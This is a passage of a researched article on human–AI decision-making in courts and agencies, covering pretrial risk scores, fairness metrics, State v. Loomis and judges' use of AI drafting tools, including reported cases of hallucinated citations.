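However, the tree did worse when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, while people who had disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and tiebreakers backed its right answers 71% of the time, whereas advised people switched to them only 34% of the time. An agency that employs people mainly to catch the software's errors might reasonably prefer advice. If it chooses the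 tree, it could make its best officers the tiebreakers, which considerably improved results in the same data.

### Weighing judgements instead of counting them

The tree gives each judgement one vote, however confident or accurate its source, whereas Bayesian methods can take confidence and accuracy into account. Suppose the officer is 90% sure that Dale qualifies and the software puts the chance at 40%. If half of all claims are valid and both estimates are calibrated with independent errors, the combined odds are 9 × (0.4/0.6), or 6 to 1 in Dale's favour. Under the tree, this would be an ordinary disagreement that requires paying a second officer.

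Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model of this kind that accounts for differences in how people and machines express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts a similar model, which learns the correlation between human and machine judgements from past cases. In the example with misleading files, ignoring this correlation would make an answer that the officer and the software agree on look 90% certain, when it is right only 86% of the time.

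People make the same mistake when they combine the evidence themselves. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call it correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's recommendation as independent when it rests partly on evidence the person has already used. An officer who has read the doctor's letter and then sees a recommendation drawn from it may count the letter twice, like the analyst with two reports from one Norvian official. In their model, correlation neglect can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's output is informative. The tree doesn't require anyone to combine the evidence, but it can still count the letter twice when it treats agreement as confirmation.

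Learning the right weights takes many past cases with known answers, and the weights may become outdated when the software or staff change. The tree needs no such data unless the agency wants to tune the threshold, but the agency still needs to know how errors overlap. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that successful methods rely on either independent judgements or data on how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. It also argues that nobody can generally guarantee independence between a person and an algorithm. An agency with good records therefore has reason to test the tree against a weighted rule on its own cases.

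### Questions with no agreed right answer

All six datasets had known answers. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, and arrest records show whether police arrested somebody again. The question of what "reliably" means in Dale's claim may have no such answer, in which case pH and pM have no clear meaning. An agency could define the right answer as whatever an appeal tribunal would decide, but only if tribunals agree with each other.

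Suppose 60% of officers would read "reliably" in a way that favours Dale. With one officer, she has a 60% chance of success. In the tree, her chance is 84% if the software applies the favourable reading and 36% if it applies the other. A three-officer vote would give her about 65%. The tree makes Dale's result depend less on which officer gets her file and makes similar cases more likely to get similar results, which is a legal benefit. But it does this by giving extra weight to the software's reading of the law, which may have come from old decisions or from the wording of a prompt.

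Matching outcomes can also hide disagreement about the reasons. Suppose the officer would refuse Dale only because her form was late, and the software would refuse her only because it classifies her as able to walk 200 metres. The tree records agreement and closes the case, although they disagree about both the form and her walking. The refusal letter then has to give reasons that only one of them reached.

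The agency could avoid some of this by using the tree for narrower questions of fact, such as how many days a week Dale can walk the distance. If the answers differ because "reliably" can be read in more than one way, a second officer's vote settles only Dale's claim. The agency would do better to send the question of what the word means to someone who has the authority to interpret the rule and can give reasons and apply the same reading to the next claimant.

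## Risk scores as advice to judges and officials

A confirmation tree works only if the first officer decides without seeing the software's answer. However, courts that use risk scores usually give the judge the score before she decides. Many US courts do this when deciding whether to release people before trial, and some do it at sentencing. Because the practice goes back decades, researchers can study its effect on real decisions.

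### From criminal record to court order

Suppose police arrest Owen Pryce, a fictional 20-year-old, for stealing a car. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the steps his case would go through in a large mid-Atlantic city.

1. The software takes facts such as Pryce's age, earlier convictions and pending charges.
2. Each fact adds points. The total runs from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest and from 0 to 73 for the risk of missing court.
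3. The software groups each total into a score from 1 to 6.
4. A fixed table turns the two scores into a recommendation. A new-arrest score of 6 always produces a recommendation to detain.
5. A judge reads a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the software ignores, such as homelessness. She usually decides before the hearing, which generally takes less than five minutes.

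Pryce scores 6. With slightly fewer points he would have scored 5, and the software would have recommended release. Release rates in this city drop by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes, so a point or two can greatly affect a defendant's chance of release.

### What a cut-off decides

Suppose we can predict that 40% of people with Pryce's score would be arrested again if released. The judge must still decide whether detention is justified, and judges in this city may detain someone only when no other conditions could reasonably ensure public safety. Setting a cut-off score for detention builds an answer to that legal question into the software.

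Let p be the chance of a new arrest after release, C the harm of the new offence and K the harm of detaining someone. If detention always prevents the offence, it does more good than harm when

p > K / C

If detention is half as harmful as the offence, the cut-off is 50% and Pryce is released. If it is a quarter as harmful, the cut-off is 25% and he stays in jail, although the prediction hasn't changed. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same point about choosing which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy. For example, a score that predicts arrests partly predicts where police will patrol.

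A risk score also doesn't show how much a judge's order would change the risk. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges need to compare what would happen under each possible order. Suppose cash bail would lower Pryce's risk of a new arrest from 40% to 38%, while regular check-ins would lower another defendant's from 20% to 10%. Pryce has the higher score, but intervening in the other case would prevent five times as many arrests on average. The order would make no difference to some defendants, who would either stay out of trouble or be arrested again regardless. Bail might increase the risk for a few, perhaps because they lose a job while they raise the money.

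### Two randomised trials

The best evidence on whether risk scores improve decisions comes from a test of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Dozens of US jurisdictions use the PSA, which calculates risk from age and criminal history. A local framework turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police affidavit, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job or family.

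*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports final results showing that the score changed judges' decisions without significantly changing outcomes. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, judges who saw the PSA released 45% on a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no payment, compared with 58% for judges who did not see it. New arrests did not differ significantly, at 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group, nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

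Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have deterred very few people. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5%, and if so, even a perfect score could have achieved little.

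The trial could count new arrests only among people who were out of jail. It also couldn't show what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

Random assignment solves part of it. Let F be the share of all people who get a signature bond and then have a new arrest, B the share who get cash bail, and T the share who would have a new arrest if everyone got a signature bond. Judges can make two kinds of mistake. They can release someone who has a new arrest, which happens with probability F, or require cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, which happens with probability B − (T − F). Adding these gives

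mistakes = 2F + B − T

Nobody knows T, but it should be the same in both groups because cases were assigned to them by a digit in the case number. T therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. In the first 1,891 cases, 2F + B was 70.0% without the PSA and 68.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed this comparison and found no significant improvement in slightly updated data. They also put bounds on how the PSA would have performed alone. For missed court dates and violent arrests, it would have made more mistakes than the judges, largely by recommending cash bail for people who would have neither missed court nor been arrested for violence.

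One weakness of the trial is that the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so they may have applied what they learned from the printouts to cases without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how changes in judges' responsiveness to a score can distort a trial's estimate.

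The newer trial, in four Utah counties, covers 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made their first decision from the file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges saw. The table shows how often judges agreed with each recommendation, based on the published counts from both trials.

| Recommendation | Dane, PSA hidden | Dane, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
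|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Something stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

Judges in Dane County were more lenient than the PSA, while judges in Utah were much harsher. The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of people there, and judges who saw that recommendation still required bail from most of them. The local frameworks differ, so the counties aren't perfectly comparable, but the effect of a score seems to depend heavily on how judges were deciding before they had it.

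### When judges depart from the score

Angelova and colleagues found a much less favourable result for judges in a study of 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

This city detained people outright, which makes the selective labels problem worse. Suppose judges release 54 of 100 people whom the score would detain, and 15 of those 54 are arrested again. If all 100 were released, the rearrest rate could be anywhere from 15% to 61%, depending on how many of the other 46 would be arrested again. With limits this wide, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the score.

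The researchers got a more precise answer because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Every judge therefore saw similar defendants, but some judges released far more of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who missed court or had a new arrest, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest if judges had released everyone. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each score cut-off, then compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges were not penalized for releasing more people.

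On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% chose whom to override no better than chance. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court can't easily use this finding to decide which judges deserve discretion, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

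The judges outperformed the score in Dane County, but most judges in this city did worse than the score. The two studies used different scores, and the one Angelova and colleagues studied had been developed and tested locally. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA at its own, fairly strict cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge. A score that ranks people well can still lead to too many bail recommendations if its cut-off is too strict. The results may also differ because Dane County judges heard from lawyers before deciding, while judges in the other city had usually made up their minds from the report.

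Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges may lawfully pursue aims other than preventing crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, where courts began using scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Defendants just inside the low-risk cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of those the score recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change relative to defendants the policy didn't cover, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

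Age explains part of this. Young defendants get high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may fully accept the prediction and still think the defendant deserves less punishment. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

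Stevenson and Doleac could observe everyone's sentence, but they could measure reoffending only after people were released. They did not try to measure it for sex offenders, most of whom were still in prison when the data ended.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Judges who reject half of the recommendations to detain are not automatically accepting the software's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the court studies they reviewed, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. In one laboratory experiment they discuss, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the software's advice.

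Automation bias means following wrong advice, so agreement rates alone can't measure it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured it directly with 1,592 members of the American public and a group of West Point cadets. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are shares of all trials, so they would rise if the advice were wrong more often. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Cadets in an experiment are under less pressure than an official with a full caseload, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance.

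Officials may also show selective adherence, accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

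The second experiment, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice, so the algorithm neither created nor prevented the bias. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might also differ from the public in other ways.

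Field studies show racial gaps that selective adherence could explain. In Virginia, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, but not across the state as a whole. In a field experiment with child-protection officials, *Better Together?* (2025) found that Black children, a small share of the sample, were nearly twice as likely to face an investigation as other children with the same risk score.

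These gaps don't prove that officials use scores selectively. Officials see facts that the score leaves out, and they may treat people differently by race with or without a score. To identify selective adherence, researchers need to compare the gap with and without advice, or change only the person's ethnicity, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did.

### Two definitions of fairness

Even if every judge followed a score consistently, people could disagree about whether the score was fair. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and police later arrest 40% of group A and 30% of group B.

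| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, new arrest | 300 | 150 |
| High score, no new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| Low score, new arrest | 100 | 150 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 400 | 600 |
| Share of high scorers with a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |

The score meets one definition of fairness, predictive parity, because a high score means a 60% chance of a new arrest in both groups. But it fails another, equalised odds, because its error rates differ between the groups. Among people who had no new arrest, 33% of group A had a high score (200 of 600), compared with 14% of group B (100 of 700).

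Better software wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made perfect predictions. Let r be a group's base rate of new arrests and v the share of its high scorers who have one. Then

false positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

If v is the same for both groups but r differs, the false positive and false negative rates can't both match. The county could equalise the false positive rates by labelling another 167 randomly chosen low scorers from group B as high risk. A high score would then mean a 60% chance of a new arrest in group A but only 44% in group B. The county would also jail more people from group B without making anyone in group A better off.

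In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the commercial risk score COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races, which can be true even if ProPublica's figures are correct.

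Which definition matters more depends partly on the decision. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not have offended if released has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly detained. Neither definition addresses errors in the base rates. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference between the 40% and 30% base rates reflects policing, and a score can satisfy predictive parity and still reproduce that effect.

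### *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS was also at issue in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

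Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated due process. He said that he couldn't check its accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that it described groups and so denied him an individualized sentence, and that it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate.

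However, the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The permitted use is hard to separate from the prohibited one, since diverting someone from prison is also a decision about whether to imprison them. The court still treated the judge as the decision-maker, whereas the EU's highest court later took a different approach to credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

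Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company's secrecy prevents disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
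- its developers designed it to help prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful with Loomis's score, but not how much less weight, if any, to give it.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested warnings about the limitations of risk scores in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer wording and information about the score's low accuracy made little difference. Judges may respond differently, but the result gives little reason to rely on warnings alone.

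### Changing how judges receive advice

Judges could instead record a decision before seeing the score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that forced people to think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, though people liked them less.

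Having officials record a decision before they see the advice suits those who follow advice too readily. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied were too reluctant to follow it, and recording a decision first might have made them more attached to that decision.

Courts can also require judges to give reasons when they override the score, which makes following it easier than rejecting it. This might help with the 90% of judges described earlier whose overrides did worse than the score, but it would also discourage overrides by the 10% who improved on it. A court could avoid this bias by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including ones where the judge agreed with the score.

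There is some evidence that a requirement like this doesn't necessarily stop people from catching errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied workers who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline and needed a supervisor's approval to override certain recommendations. They were still less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong. The paper also cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

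Judges who answer to voters may follow a risk score to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. A judge who releases someone against the software's advice risks blame if that person commits a crime, while few voters will hear about a defendant who was detained unnecessarily.

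Changing how the score is presented seems to affect decisions most. According to Plausibly Exogenous' research summary *Algorithmic Help* (2023), Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when they also began receiving explicit recommendations for lenient bail in cases below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, although the predictions were the same. Albright suggests that recommendations change how risky certain decisions are for judges. A judge who follows one can point to it if the release goes badly. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they had a similar fear of blame.

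The Kentucky change also had an unintended effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This could happen without any judge treating the two groups differently, if the judges who ignored the recommendations heard more Black defendants' cases. To close a gap with that cause, the state would have to look at which courts were following the recommendations, because training judges to avoid stereotypes wouldn't help.

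## AI drafts reviewed by judges, arbitrators and officials

A language model can draft a judge's order, with findings, reasons and citations, for her to check. A risk score gives her only a number, and she still has to write the order herself. Some judges and arbitrators already work from AI drafts, but courts disagree about how much of the writing may be delegated.

Suppose the agency refuses Ruth Dale's disability claim and she appeals to a tribunal. Her file is 300 pages long. With AI, the appeal might go through these steps:

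1. Tribunal staff load the agency's decision, the medical records and Dale's grounds of appeal into the software.
2. The software summarises the evidence and arranges it by date.
3. It lists the issues that the judge has to decide.
4. It drafts a result and the reasons for it.
5. The judge checks the draft, edits it and signs it.

The judge has authority over the decision throughout, but she first gets involved at the fifth step, and by then the software may have left her little to decide.

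### How a draft can settle a case early

Dale's file includes a diary in which her physiotherapist noted each day whether Dale could walk 200 metres. She managed it on 20 of the 70 days. The software could write either of these drafts from the same file.

| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Facts selected | The physiotherapist recorded 20 walks of 200 metres | Dale walked 200 metres on 20 days out of 70 |
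| Issue | Can she walk 200 metres? | Can she reliably walk 200 metres? |
| Result | Appeal dismissed | Appeal allowed |

The statements in the first draft are true. A judge who followed the page reference to the diary would find the 20 walks, but if the link took her to a single entry, she might never see the 50 days on which Dale couldn't do the walk. Checking references is a good way to catch statements that the file doesn't support, but it can easily miss what the software omitted.

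The wording of the issue matters even more. The first draft's question is easy to answer because nobody disputes that Dale can sometimes walk 200 metres. If the question includes the word "reliably", the same evidence can favour her.

Drafting a result before the judge decides also makes that result less work for her than the opposite one. Suppose she needs half an hour to check and sign a draft, but three hours to write her own reasons for the opposite result. If she has six appeals to decide, accepting every draft takes three hours, while rejecting two of them takes eight. When she is unsure about Dale's appeal, the time saved gives her a reason to follow the draft that is unrelated to his case. The tribunal could reduce this pressure by having the software draft both results, or draft nothing until the judge has recorded her decision.

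### One judge's test

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, tried AI tools on one of his own cases, a challenge to about two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. In *Judging AI* (2025), Rodriguez found the tools most useful for locating and summarising evidence.

Rodriguez's staff loaded about a thousand documents into a system from Merlin, which sells document-search software to lawyers. When they asked how curbside voting works in Texas, it produced a summary within seconds that drew on several witnesses and linked each point to the testimony. Rodriguez cites a common estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages an hour. At that rate the transcripts would take 200 hours, and his own clerks and interns were much slower. An intern's summary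 of the same topic was more focused, partly because Rodriguez had asked him to cover only one witness on one day. Rodriguez thought the intern's version would have been better for pasting into an opinion. He used Merlin's summary as a starting point for finding the evidence, which he then read.

Drafting went less well. After publishing his own ruling on whether a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech, Rodriguez asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for findings and conclusions on that issue alone. The model first wrote 1,685 summaries covering all the documents, then used them to write a 12-page answer. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other provisions and with parties who weren't challenging this one, including some no longer in the case. The discussion of standing, meaning whether each plaintiff had the right to sue, was too general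 to use.

The model chose strict scrutiny, the same legal test Rodriguez chose. He suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs, who argued for that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. A reviewer who checked only whether the test was right would have approved the draft, but favoring the side with more briefs could produce the wrong answer when that side has the weaker argument.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and current models would very probably write a better draft. Drafting from summaries would still be risky, because the model can't use anything the summaries leave out. If 1% of those 1,685 summaries left out something important, about 17 would be faulty, and the judge wouldn't know which ones.

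Rodriguez responded by putting more of his own judgement into the prompt. His second version named the relevant parties, told the model what to call the restriction and asked only for findings of fact. He could be this precise partly because he had already decided the case. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), he estimated that AI could have cut the time spent on his 130-page ruling from ten months to two. A judge new to the case would need some of the saved time to learn it well enough to ask the right questions.

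### Use and failure in judges' offices

Rodriguez also helped to run a survey of his fellow judges, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). Judges used tools built for lawyers, such as those in the Westlaw database, more often than general chatbots.

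The low response rate makes the 62% uncertain. The share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply use AI, to 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer, and random sampling doesn't correct for that. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey provides almost no information about them.

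Rules vary between judges' offices, or chambers. About a third of the judges permit or encourage AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibit it, 18% discourage it without banning it, and 24% have no official policy. Nearly half said court administrators had not offered them any training. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for some first drafts of orders, told Bloomberg Government that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may assume it is allowed.

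Two federal judges withdrew opinions in 2025 because of AI errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes their explanations. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals wrote that this broke the rules of his chambers and the law school. In Mississippi, a law clerk working for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order from information on the public docket. Wingate's chambers normally review each draft several times and use software to check citations, but someone filed an early draft before the review.

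So the ban in one court and the review procedure in the other both failed because people didn't follow them. Nobody knows how often this happens, since the office that administers the federal courts doesn't systematically track such incidents. Its interim guidance warns judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends that they verify all AI output.

*What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) recounts a March 2026 report by the newspaper *La Presse* about a Quebec judge who used AI to write a judgment that cited invented cases.

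Judges can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a chatbot may wrongly confirm that it exists. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes a South African case in which lawyers cited nine cases, only two of which existed. To test ChatGPT, Judge Bezuidenhout entered one of the doubtful citations, and it wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. Models have improved since that January 2025 judgment, but looking up the case in a law report is still a better check.

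Research tools that search a legal database should invent fewer cases, though they may retrieve the wrong ones. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that precedent changes with each new ruling and that it is unclear how AI systems keep up. A draft that relies on a real but overruled case would pass a check for invented citations.

### Where courts draw the line

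The judiciary of England and Wales relies mainly on judges to review AI output. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decisions but does not replace them. According to Legal Futures' *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026), the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every output and remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off.

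Legal Futures lists English court pilots of AI for summaries, transcripts, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies and document analysis. The list doesn't include drafting reasons, but summaries, chronologies and document analysis all involve selecting facts, which is where the first draft in Dale's case went wrong. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains that separate guidance for judges suggests AI can help summarise long texts but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The guidance is stricter than practice in the US, where research is the main use. It also seems at odds with a planned trial in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants* reports that the Ministry of Justice wants the assistants to conduct legal research as well as analyse case material.

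*Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, September 2026) reported that Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts had jointly adopted guidelines that make judging the exclusive responsibility of judges. According to Lee, judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons.

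Under these guidelines, Dale's judge could ask the software to find the diary but not to explain what it proves. The line between rephrasing and drafting is harder to apply. Suppose the judge types "She can do it only two days in seven, so she qualifies" and asks for two polished paragraphs. If the software adds a sentence about why the assessor's evidence carries less weight, it has supplied a reason the judge never wrote. The guidelines tell judges to avoid the tool when in doubt and not to enter draft judgments or notes on current cases into commercial tools. There is no approved secure tool, so for now even the permitted uses are hard to put into practice.

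South Africa has no final policy yet, but one of its judges has discussed the problem in detail. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, a temporary appointee, ordered that they stay and then kept that order in force while the father tried to appeal. Lawyers for both sides agreed that the second judgment contained 11 errors in its references. Some were wrong citations for real cases, and others were quotations from a real case that included words from a different one. The acting judge also cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs.

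All three judges who heard the father's appeal upheld the order. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not had a chance to respond. Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". She would accept AI for summaries, research, editing and drafting support, as long as the judge checks the output and takes responsibility for it. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court.

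That is more permissive than Quebec's rule because it allows help with drafting, but it is also harder to enforce. Although an appeal court can identify a nonexistent case such as *Lubbe*, it can't tell from a judgment with correct citations whether the judge reached the conclusion or merely approved it.

Opperman regards invented authorities as more serious when they come from a judge. Opposing lawyers check each other's citations before the ruling, but nobody checks the judge's. She sent her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers, which can investigate the acting judge. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so discipline and appeal are the main remedies.

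India's Supreme Court went further on 2 July 2026, when it set aside a company tribunal's decision that relied on invented precedents. In the ruling, which Opperman quotes, the court held that such a decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the false material did not influence the result. The ruling does not affect other uses of AI.

The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, and it spares the losing party from having to prove that the false case made a difference. But it can penalise a winning party who did nothing wrong. In *FJL v TGO*, it would have cancelled an order that three judges thought was right, and the children might have had to change schools while another judge started again. Opperman instead reconsidered the matter herself using real cases, and came to the same conclusion. The father got the proper decision he had not received before,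 without further delay, but this approach depends on the appeal court having time to redo the work.

A second South African case is closer to the boundary. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a bank wanted to repossess a man's car, and he claimed that it had not credited some of his payments. Mawson reports that the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the man's records with the bank's, checked the result and disclosed this in the judgment. The reconciliation showed the bank had credited the payments, and the man lost the car. Matching payments is clerical work, but here it resolved the main factual dispute. Because the judge disclosed the use of ChatGPT, the man could at least check the figures and challenge them on appeal.

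### An arbitrator's assistant

Long before language models, a South African court had to decide how much of an arbitrator's ruling someone else may write. In 1999 a senior attorney, Peter Reynolds, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical business. His assistant, Dario Milo, took notes at the hearing, did research, discussed the merits with him and wrote the first draft of the award. The sellers lost their claim, learned of Milo's role from the fee records and argued that Milo, rather than Reynolds, had decided the case.

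The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected this argument. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems*, Smalberger (2002) held that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision, and that the test is whether he "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds passed because the parties had agreed that he could have a paid assistant, he had told Milo his views and intended result before Milo started writing, and he then spent 15 hours considering, discussing and rewriting the draft, including parts he disagreed with.

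The court also found that Reynolds had made an important legal error about whether one debt cancelled out another, but this was not misconduct because the error was honest and his own. The test therefore concerns who made the decision, and an arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award without thinking about it could fail it even if the award is flawless.

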